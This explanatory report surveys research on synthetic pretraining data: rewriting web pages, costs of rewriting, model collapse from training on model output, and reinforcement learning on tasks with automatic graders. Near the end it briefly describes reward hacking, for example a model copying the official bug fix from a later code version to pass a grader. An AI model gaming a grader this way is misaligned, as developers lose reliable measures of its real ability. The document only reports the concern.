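Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. They had an existing chat model paraphrase web pages in set styles, such as that of a Wikipedia article or a list of questions and answers, and trained new models on both the originals and the paraphrases. They attribute the new models' better performance to the paraphrases being better written and closer in style to the tests.

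The data company DatologyAI tried a more varied set of rewrites in *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025). The team mixed 60% lightly filtered web text with 40% rewritten text and compared the result with the web text alone, and with a mixture that used the rewritten part of Nemotron-CC instead. The table gives average accuracy on 14 tests:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Web text alone | With Nemotron-CC rewrites | With BeyondWeb rewrites |
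|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 50.7% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 180 billion | 53.5% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| 8 billion | 180 billion | 56.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% |

With the BeyondWeb rewrites, the largest model needed only 23 billion tokens to match the web-only model's result after 180 billion. But this comparison overstates the benefit of rewriting. The team rewrote a carefully selected part of a better web collection, so some of the gain comes from choosing better pages. DatologyAI, which developed BeyondWeb, also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells data curation.

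The style of the rewrites matters a lot. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared 12 sets of rewriting instructions. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half from rewritten pages and half from high-scoring FineWeb pages, and averaged the scores on 12 tests. Training on DCLM alone, the best filtered web dataset, gave a score of 13.8. The four new styles all did better, with 15.3 for mathematics problems, 14.8 for tables, 14.5 for lists of frequently asked questions and 14.3 for tutorials. Of the eight older styles, only a varied set of questions and answers clearly beat DCLM, scoring 14.6. Plain summaries and Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored lower than DCLM.

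The tests included mathematics problems and questions about tables, so some of the gain may come from practice with the test formats. In a *BeyondWeb* experiment, raising naturally occurring conversational text from under 4% to 50% of the training data improved the average score by only 0.9 points, which suggests that the effect of such practice is limited.

### Recycling the pages that filters discard

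Rewriting could also make use of poor web pages. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with pages that had passed simple rules but not yet a strict quality filter. The researchers had Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, work out the purpose of each page, plan an improved version and write it. They scored the results and kept the best 10%. About 82% of these came from pages that the strict filter would have discarded.

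The researchers compared this mixture with good web text alone, and with twice as much good web text. Every model of a given size trained on the same total number of tokens, so a smaller dataset meant more passes. The table gives average scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Parameters | Training tokens, in billions | Good web text | Good web text and rewrites | Twice as much good web text |
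|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 56 | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 138 | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Adding rewrites worked at least as well as doubling the supply of good text, although at 3 billion parameters this depended on the proportion of rewrites. The model of that size scored 37.5 with 40% rewrites but 36.4 with 50%, which was below the model trained on twice as much web text. Training on rewrites alone was worse than training on the original good text, with scores of 27.0 and 28.9 for the smallest model.

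Some of this benefit must have come from Llama's own knowledge. In one example, the original page is spam, a string of random words broken up by phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The rewritten page gives three methods for putting a spreadsheet into the note-taking program OneNote, none of which were on the original page. A model that fills gaps like this can also make things up, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewrites did better on tests of truthfulness and world knowledge than the one trained without them.

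### How much the rewriter's knowledge matters

Larger rewriters produce better training text only up to a point, which suggests that rewriting does not work mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a 6.2-billion-parameter model scored 14.4 with text from a 270-million-parameter rewriter, 16.9 with text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, and 16.7 with text from a 27-billion-parameter rewriter. Complicated instructions, such as those in *Recycling the Web*, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter than with a 1-billion-parameter one. In *BeyondWeb*, the gains were small above 3 billion parameters, and the rewriter with the lowest general test scores of the four produced the best training text.

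These rewriters had learned from trillions of tokens, far more than the models trained on their output. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed most of that advantage in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of educational web text, then trained a new model of the same size on the text and its rewrites. The rewriter's only other training data was 4,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model, 7 million tokens in total, which taught it to follow instructions. At every size they tried, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, some mixture of originals and rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run on the originals alone.

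That is the strongest evidence that rewriting can help frontier developers. A model can evidently learn more from a text by seeing its content in several forms, even if the rewriter has learned little from any other source. Code and mathematics seem to be different. When the same researchers used an outside rewriter trained on large collections of both, training only on rewrites cut the loss on code by about half compared with training only on educational web text. The rewrites contained almost no code, so the web text must have been a very poor source for learning code.

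### Generating text from prompts

Text generated from short prompts has a weaker record. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text, rewritten web pages and textbook chapters that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote from prompts. Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did. In the textbook results, the researchers saw some signs of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on model output.

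Much of the benefit of generated textbooks may come from condensing information, which summarizing can do with less computation. *BeyondWeb* compared Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks and stories, with simple summaries of web pages, using 1-billion-parameter models and 20 billion training tokens. Models trained on Cosmopedia scored 47.1%, compared with 46.7% for summaries and 45.5% for repeated web text.

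Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, got better results by tying generated text more closely to documents. They extracted concepts from several web pages on mathematics, combined them at random, and had models write questions and answers about the combinations. They then trained existing Llama models further on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this text and fitted a formula to the error rate on a mathematics test:

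Error = B/(Dₗ + D^β) + E

Here D is the number of synthetic tokens, Dₗ represents what the model had already learned about mathematics, and E is the error that would remain however much text the researchers added. The formula predicts that gains shrink after about 300 billion tokens. That figure is 67 times the largest amount tested and comes from further training in one subject, yet it is often treated as a ceiling for synthetic data. The fitted curves also cross, and at 4 trillion tokens they predict higher accuracy for the model with 3 billion parameters (84.4%) than for the one with 8 billion (83.2%), which is hard to believe.

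### A scaling law for rewrites

The experiments disagree about how much rewritten text is too much. Kang and colleagues found that the best share settled at around 30%. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewrites reached the same loss as web text alone with 5 to 10 times less training, while rewrites alone had no advantage. Roberts and colleagues explain why the best share varies, with a formula that adds two terms to the one from Hoffmann and colleagues:

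L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T is the amount of unique human text.

E(R) is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited training:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ × ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ × ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The λₙ term is the harm from removing human text, and the λₛ term is the benefit of adding rewrites. Each λ reflects how much of the test text one source covers better than the other, and each ρ reflects how well the other source covers that part.

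F is a penalty for repeating human text, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues:

F = P × (1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

The expression (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes over the human text. The penalty is zero up to one pass. It shrinks as the share of rewrites grows, at a rate set by s. The researchers measured loss in bits per byte and fitted the formula separately for plentiful and scarce text:

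| Coefficient | Plentiful human text | 5 billion unique tokens, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| E₀ | 0.701 | 1.040 |
| λₙ, ρₙ | 0.0241, 0.0246 | 0.0823, 0.0872 |
| λₛ, ρₛ | 0.0113, 0.0001 | 0.0041, 0.0001 |
| A, α | 18.35, 0.205 | Included in E₀ |
| B, β | 44.6, 0.236 | 444,000, 0.647 |
| P, s | Not needed | 0.0174, 2.08 |

The fit for plentiful text also has a small correction for models that are larger or smaller than the best size for their budget.

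When text is plentiful, the formula puts the best share of rewritten text at about 33%, before counting the cost of rewriting. The exact share hardly matters, because replacing a tenth of the human text brings 92% of the possible reduction in E, and any share from 10% to 70% brings at least 88%. The researchers tested the prediction by training four models with 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each. The average loss over 16 kinds of text was 1.061 with no rewrites, 0.983 with 32% rewrites, 0.988 with 50% and 1.052 with rewrites alone.

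This run is also some evidence against extrapolations by Kang and colleagues, which suggested that larger models benefit less from synthetic text. But the gain was very uneven. A third of it came from computer code. For ordinary web text, rewriting made almost no difference as long as fresh text was plentiful, and the loss on web pages from C4 was 0.827 without rewrites and 0.828 with them.

### How far rewriting stretches a fixed stock

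Some experiments that seem to address a shortage of text use models that are barely short of it. In one *BeyondWeb* test, 1-billion-parameter models were trained on 20 billion tokens. Two passes over 10 billion tokens scored 45.5%, and a single pass over 20 billion scored 46.2%, so repeated text was worth nearly as much as fresh text. Replacing the second pass with rewritten text raised the score to 50.4%, which *BeyondWeb* presents as breaking through the "data wall". The result shows that rewriting improved the text, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a developer has to use the same documents many times.

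The 5-billion-token experiment by Roberts and colleagues comes closer to a real shortage. They spent up to 24 times the computation of one pass over the text and counted the cost of writing the rewrites. For the 3-billion-parameter model, their fitted formula gives these best mixtures:

| Computation, in passes over the text | Best share of rewrites | Rewritten tokens per original token | Loss, in bits per byte |
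|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 0.4 | 1.199 |
| 6 | 30% | 1.5 | 1.175 |
| 12 | 45% | 4 | 1.163 |
| 24 | 57% | 10 | 1.159 |

Most of the gain therefore comes from the first four or so versions of each document, though making a dozen did no harm. The last two rows differ by less than the formula's typical error of 0.015. In the actual runs, the best mixture at the largest budget was 71% rewrites, with about 12 rewritten tokens for each unique original token and 4.7 passes over the originals. Its loss was about 1.165, only slightly lower than that of the best run with an eighth less computation.

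Variety probably determines how soon the gains level off. The researchers generated several versions in each of four formats. *BeyondWeb* reports that in longer runs, the advantage of question-and-answer rewrites soon stopped growing, while the advantage of a more varied set was still growing at the end. Rewritten text is also less varied than the original web text. Nguyen and colleagues counted the distinct pairs of neighboring words in samples of equal length and found the most in the web text.

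The original text is still necessary. With the largest budget, training only on rewrites gave a loss of 1.264, much worse than the best mixture of rewrites and originals. Training only on the originals gave a loss of 1.512, because the model overfitted after about three passes.

A model of the same size would need roughly 23 billion fresh tokens to match the best mixture's loss of 1.165 according to the fitted formula for scarce text, or roughly 40 billion according to the one for plentiful text. Rewriting and repetition together therefore made the original 5 billion tokens worth about five to eight times as many fresh tokens, while repetition alone made them worth at most twice as many.

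The comparison probably understates the benefit of repetition. Roberts and colleagues chose their training settings using a small model and 2.5 billion tokens and did not adjust them for many passes over the data. Strong weight decay would have delayed the overfitting. Rewriting roughly doubles the effective stock when compared with the threefold gain from repetition that Chai and Xiong measured. Nguyen and colleagues also observed a doubling, using a different method.

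Rewriting therefore replaces some fresh text, and helps more than repetition can. But a twofold gain would delay a shortage by only about nine months if datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, or by a year and a half at the recent pace of 1.6. The evidence is also limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters and datasets thousands of times smaller than the stock of web text.

### What rewriting costs

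On top of the usual 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token, a developer pays for about 2 FLOP per parameter of the rewriter to read each token of the original, and 2 more to write each token of the new version. With Nᵣ for the size of the rewriter, Roberts and colleagues put the total at

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

Rewriting all of a new model's training text with a model of the same size adds two thirds to the computation needed for training. If the developer also discards a third of the rewrites, the total is twice the computation needed for training alone.

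In practice, the computation required can be much lower or much higher. The rewriter for the 22-billion-parameter model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so rewriting a third of the text added less than 2% to the computation. At the other extreme, Nguyen and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter rewriter and kept a tenth of its output. They generated about 400 billion tokens, using 88,000 H100-hours per 100 billion, or about 350,000 in all. Training their largest model would take about 4,000 H100-hours if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed.

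Counting FLOP also understates the chip time needed to generate text, because a model writes one token after another, which uses chips less efficiently than training does. The 88,000 hours imply that the chips ran at about 9% of their peak speed, although some of that time may have gone to the plan the model wrote before each rewrite.

By these figures, the compute needed to rewrite text for a very large run depends almost entirely on the rewriter's size. If a third of the text were rewritten for Epoch AI's 2030 scenario of a 2e29 FLOP run, a rewriter as large as the new model would add 22% to the FLOP, but at 9% efficiency it would use about as many chip-hours as the training itself. A rewriter with 3 billion parameters would add less than 0.01% to the FLOP. Since small rewriters have done about as well as large ones, compute is unlikely to limit rewriting. A developer can also use the same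 rewrites to train several models.

Rewriting can be worth the computation it takes, even on a small scale. *RePro* (2025) describes a rewriter up to 87 times faster than the one in *Recycling the Web*. The researchers compared a 1-billion-parameter model trained with its rewrites against one trained on four passes over good web text, using the same total computation for each. The model trained with rewrites did better in all five categories of tests.

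### What developers report

Many developers now use rewritten text in pretraining, but few say how much. *BeyondWeb* names Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report substantial use of rewriting or clear gains from it, without giving amounts. DatologyAI used its own rewrites in a 7-trillion-token dataset for a small model from Arcee AI, but does not say what share of the dataset they made up.

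The best-documented large case is Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, which has about 2 trillion rewritten tokens. Niklaus and colleagues report that several recent models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. Qwen3 therefore used less human text than its published total of 36 trillion training tokens, though probably not much less.

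## What repeated training on model output does to later models

Most experiments on rewriting cover a single round, in which one model produces text and another trains on it. As AI writing spreads on the web, models will increasingly train on the output of earlier models, which themselves trained partly on model output. Errors can build up over successive rounds until later models lose much of the variety in the original data, a problem called model collapse. Collapse happens reliably when each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but most experiments find little or no damage when developers keep the human text and keep adding to it.

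### A worked example with heights

Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 170 centimeters and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of people are within 10 centimeters of the average. Measure 100 people and fit a bell curve to the results. This curve is a very simple generative model. Then draw 100 random heights from it, discard the original measurements, fit a second curve to the new heights, and repeat.

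The average is fitted to the sampled heights, so they are slightly closer to it than to the true average. With n heights, this multiplies the expected variance (the square of the standard deviation) by (n − 1)/n in each generation, a loss of 1% when n is 100. Random variation removes about another 1% per generation in a typical run, because successive changes multiply. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance.

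| Generation | Typical standard deviation, in centimeters | Chance of a height 30 centimeters above the average |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 10.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

After ten generations the curve looks almost unchanged, but very tall people are only a third as common. The average also drifts, typically by about 8 centimeters after 100 generations. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when calculating the variance corrects the loss of very tall people. But *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the spread still shrinks to zero eventually.

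Larger samples slow this down. With 10,000 heights, the same loss takes about 100 times as many generations. That might seem to protect language models, which train on trillions of tokens, but much of what they learn appears in only a few places. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the chance that a word disappears in one generation as

(1 − p)^M

where p is the word's share of the text and M is the number of tokens generated. A word that makes up one in a million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a million generated tokens. If later models cannot produce a word they have never seen, the loss is permanent. After ten rounds in which new text completely replaces the old, the word has an 84% chance of being gone. Its expected frequency stays the same, because in the runs where it survives it has become about six times as common on average. Real language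 models give every word at least a tiny probability, so they lose rare words less abruptly.

### The experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They first trained the model further on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it generate the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and so on.

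When the team kept none of the original text, performance worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 40%, although the paper elsewhere gives the first model's average perplexity as 34. When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

The damage was clearer in the generated text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a slightly confused discussion of architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

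Part of this decline came from the method used to generate text. The team used beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. As Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForTIFAI*, such methods produce too much common text even when the model is perfect. The experiment also discarded most or all of the human text after the first round, which no developer has a reason to do.

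### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether discarding old data was the main cause of model collapse. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new set of the same size. In one series of runs, the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other, the researchers added them to all the data from earlier rounds.

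The loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Because accumulation also gave the models more data, the researchers tried replacing the old stories with ever larger sets of new ones. The loss still rose, though more slowly. It also rose faster when the models chose more predictable words, which supports the criticism of beam search.

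The researchers explained these results using linear regression, which fits a simple formula to noisy data. The error after the first fit is e. Each later dataset comes from the latest fitted formula plus fresh random noise.

- With replacement, each round's noise carries over in full to the next fit, so the error after n rounds is n × e.
- With accumulation, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total at that point, so their noise moves the fit by only 1/i as much. The error is a squared quantity, so round i adds e/i². The total is e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²), which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times e.
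- If a larger synthetic dataset replaces the old one each time, round i adds e/i. That sum has no upper limit, but it grows slowly.

| Rounds | Error with replacement | Error with larger replacements | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Keeping the error bounded is much easier than replacing human data. After 100 rounds, the accumulated dataset is 100 times as large as the original, but the error is 63% higher than at the start. With 100 times as much real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value. In this calculation, synthetic data does limited harm when the developer keeps the real data, but it adds nothing to the supply of useful data.

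Accumulation also worked less well for images. In a test with photos of faces, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### Whether a small synthetic share does harm

The main reply came from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They also used linear regression, but asked what happens when a dataset keeps growing while a fixed share of it is synthetic. For large datasets, the error is approximately

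σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of parameters, n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. More data reduces the first part of the error but not the second, so the error eventually stops falling. According to the abstract, this can happen with as little as 1% synthetic data.

The warning is correct for this kind of model, but 1% synthetic data has a tiny effect. The formula squares the synthetic share, so a 1% share leaves a ten-thousandth of the error that would remain after training on synthetic data alone. A 10% share leaves a hundredth, and a 35% share leaves about an eighth. With σ² at 1 and c² at 0.1, which the researchers call high quality, the second part of the error equals the first after 100,000 examples per parameter with 1% synthetic data, or after 1,000 with 10%.

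The definition of synthetic data is also very broad. It covers any training data that differ from the test data, so ordinary web pages would count if the model were tested on medical articles. The formula assumes that the additional data only mislead the model, but deliberately rewritten text often helps.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small versions of GPT-2 on simple stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected a plateau at larger scale but did not observe one. When trained only on synthetic text, larger models did better than smaller ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond 30 billion.

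*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from much of the same team, treats collapse as a change in scaling laws, where each additional token improves the model less than usual. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, its formulas imply that enough real data restores the original scaling, but no amount of synthetic data alone does.

Some of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers in *Position* (2025) and found eight definitions. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team, who defined collapse as error that grows without limit, cited the same chart as evidence against it. Under Dohmatob's definition in *Strong Model Collapse*, collapse occurs when additional data stops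 helping. A developer could therefore avoid the unlimited growth in error that Gerstgrasser's team describes and still find that more data doesn't improve the model.

### Adding real data in every round

None of Gerstgrasser's models received new human text after the first round, but people keep adding some to the web. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), later published in *Physical Review Letters*, examined how much new real data is needed to prevent collapse. It studied a family of classical statistical models that includes many textbook probability distributions, and found that a single real data point in each round can be enough, however much synthetic data is used.

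That summary makes the result sound stronger than it is. The parameters settle into a range in which the probability of any particular set is proportional to

e^(−2mD)

where m is the number of real data points per round and D measures how far the resulting model is from the real distribution. This is roughly the precision of a model fitted to 2m real data points. One real example per round therefore stops the model from degenerating completely, but leaves it about as accurate as a model fitted to two real examples. The researchers also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than the theory assumes.

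Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, came closer to the situation of a developer who crawls the web. In their calculation, each new batch of data mixes real samples with the latest model's output, nobody knows which is which, and the developer keeps everything. The model is again a bell curve. They proved that it eventually converges on the truth with any fixed share of real data above zero, but it learns much more slowly once model output exceeds half of each new batch:

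| Model output in each new batch | Increase in data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.4 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | 10^15 times |

In one simulation, a pool of 1 million samples, 90% of them model output, was only about as useful as 100 real samples. The pool contained about 100,000 real samples, so removing the synthetic ones would have made it roughly a thousand times more useful.

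When less than half of the pool is model output, the loss is moderate. The same equations imply that a large pool with 35% model output is worth about as much as a pool of real samples 30% of its size. Since 65% of the pool is real, detecting and removing all the model output would slightly more than double its value. With 10% model output, this would add only about an eighth. Bestvater's team found that AI-written pages made up about 35% of recent web pages and 10% of a whole crawl, so the web was still below the halfway point in mid-2026.

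Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model repeatedly on a mixture of small photos and its own output. Whenever the new data included some real photos, the model's images became better than those from the first round, though they improved more slowly when there were fewer real photos. With a large share of generated images, improvement eventually stopped, which the bell-curve theory does not predict.

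### What selection changes

These experiments train models on earlier models' output without selecting from it. On the web, people decide what to publish, and developers then filter what they collect. Riis studied the effect of such choices with simple models that generate each word based on the previous few.

When everything these models write is published, the text gradually loses any structure too long for them to reproduce. If text is selected for quality, correctness or novelty before publication, some of that structure survives indefinitely. But a filter that keeps only finished proofs and working programs also discards the failed attempts from which a model might learn to search for a solution or find a bug. Riis's results are exact for these simple models, but large language models may behave differently.

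The risk of collapse also depends on how the data is filtered. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites a proof that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse, and a study in which biased selection speeds it up. Average scores can hide damage to particular skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), accumulated synthetic data strengthened the mathematical skills that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was already good at and weakened some of the others.

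Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues changed the training method instead of the data. A model tends to assign unusually high probabilities to text it generated, so their method ignores any token whose probability is already above a threshold such as 0.9. In their tests, models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. In a bell-curve version of the test, however, setting the threshold too low made the spread grow without limit. Parker (2026) reports in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* that the study has since appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

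### How the experiments compare with practice

The worst results come from setups that discard or overwrite human text:

| Study | Earlier human text | New human text in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, first test | Discarded | None | Perplexity rises by about 40% |
| Shumailov and colleagues, second test | 10% kept | None | Slight decline |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | All kept | None | No rise in loss on text |
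| Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues | Overwritten by the latest model | Yes | Collapse with ordinary training |
| Turgeman and Tirer | All kept | Yes | Error falls, but slowly above 50% model output |

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues call their setup realistic because the dataset grows and includes new human text in every round. But the latest model also rewrites all the earlier text each time, which does not happen to real archives. By the sixth round, only about 15% of the data is human. Even so, the researchers could not reliably observe collapse in fewer than six rounds.

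Developers keep their old data. FineWeb, for example, still includes web pages from 2013. They also filter out repetitive and garbled text, which would remove much of what the later models in these experiments wrote. And they often generate text with a stronger model than the one they are training, while in most of these experiments each model learns from one of about equal ability. The leading developers can't do this because they have no stronger model to use.

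Results so far suggest that collapse has not stopped progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. But that loss is averaged over code, so it could improve even while a model lost rare facts in other subjects. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the disappearance of rare content the most realistic danger, and think standard practice can avoid the more catastrophic forms of collapse.

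### What collapse means for the supply

Research on collapse does not set a maximum useful share of synthetic text. The 50% threshold comes from a calculation with a bell curve and applies to output that nobody has selected or labeled. A developer who deliberately rewrites documents knows which text is synthetic and can keep the originals. In the rewriting experiments, the best mixtures were sometimes more than half synthetic. But an estimate of the data supply should not count unselected output from a similar model as additional text, because it adds very little at best and can make the human text mixed with it less useful.

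Collapse therefore matters mainly for new web crawls. Even if AI wrote every page added to Common Crawl after 2026, it would take about ten years for AI-written pages to outnumber the others. If 35% of new text is AI-written, the twofold loss in the bell-curve calculation is small compared with the 16-fold range in estimates of the indexed web.

Text from before 2023 is valuable because people almost certainly wrote it. Shumailov and colleagues expect companies that collected web text before AI writing became common to have an advantage. The advantage is limited because anyone can download Common Crawl's older archives, but it is greater for printed books and for web pages that have since disappeared or that Common Crawl never copied.

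An old archive cannot cover later events, scientific results or software, so developers will still need recent human text. Recent text is also the most mixed with AI writing. Reliable ways to identify human text, such as detectors, dated records or direct agreements with publishers, will become more valuable as the AI share grows, especially if it passes half.

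## Data from tasks whose answers can be checked

Unfiltered model output adds little to the data supply, but for some tasks a program can reliably select good output by comparing an answer with the known one, running a piece of code or verifying the steps of a proof. Training on the selected output takes very little human text, so developers could use far more computation without more web text. But they also need problems of suitable difficulty, software for models to practice in, and graders that models cannot exploit, and these are in limited supply too.

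### How scored attempts become training data

A developer has the model write many attempts at a problem, which differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In rejection fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on only the correct attempts, as if they were ordinary text. Reinforcement learning uses the incorrect ones as well. In GRPO, a common method, the training program compares each score with the average for the same problem, then makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, the average is 0.125, so the correct attempt is 0.875 above it and the others are 0.125 below.

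The model wrote all this text itself, so the new information comes from the marks. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. It then needs 1/p attempts on average for each correct answer, and the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A mark provides the most information when the outcome is hardest to predict. The last column shows this information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

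| Success rate | Average attempts per correct answer | Chance of a correct answer in 64 attempts | Bits per mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | Nearly 100% | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | 96% | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% | 0.01 |
| 0% | No limit | 0% | 0 |

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 50%, the model needs 2 attempts per correct answer on average, instead of 20. By then it may also be solving some harder problems often enough to learn from them.

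### From board games to proofs

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess this way without any human games. It started with only the rules, played 44 million games against itself and trained on the moves and results. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A language model cannot start from nothing, because random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. Pretraining on human text raises the model's success rate enough for the marks to be useful.

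The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason that reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate, raised a base model's score on a competition mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Proof checkers extend the method to problems without a known answer. In a formal language such as Lean, a program can check whether every step of a proof follows from the previous ones, so the developer needs only a precise statement to prove. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of statements that a model had translated from ordinary mathematics into Lean. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

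### What becomes scarce

For a newsletter article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that supply them. They report that developers buy environments and tasks. An environment is the setting in which a model works, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. A task is an instruction together with a grader, such as a request to fix a bug and a set of tests that the fixed code must pass. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while coding environments often contain only one.

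A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also found that problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results for all three models tested. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

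Problems therefore become less useful for training as the model improves. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The share of problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass, its success rate rose from 69% to 77% on the training problems but stayed at about 72% on new ones. Repeating problems seems to have much the same limit as repeating text.

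The grader has to be reliable because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. Exploiting a flaw in the grader is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the official fix in a later version of the code. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named reward hacking as a top concern. The main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, since suppliers have to manage many experts and make sure the experts aren't just having a model do the work.

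Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. One startup estimates that training on a task takes about $2,400 of computation, so a bad task can waste more than it cost to write. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. Spending all of that on this kind of training would require about 8 million tasks, which would cost between $1.6 billion and $16 billion to write. No developer would spend its whole budget this way, but tasks could still become a major expense. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

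### The market for expert-written tasks

The revenue of Mercor, a company that hires experts for AI developers, gives an idea of how fast demand is growing. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make AI models. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

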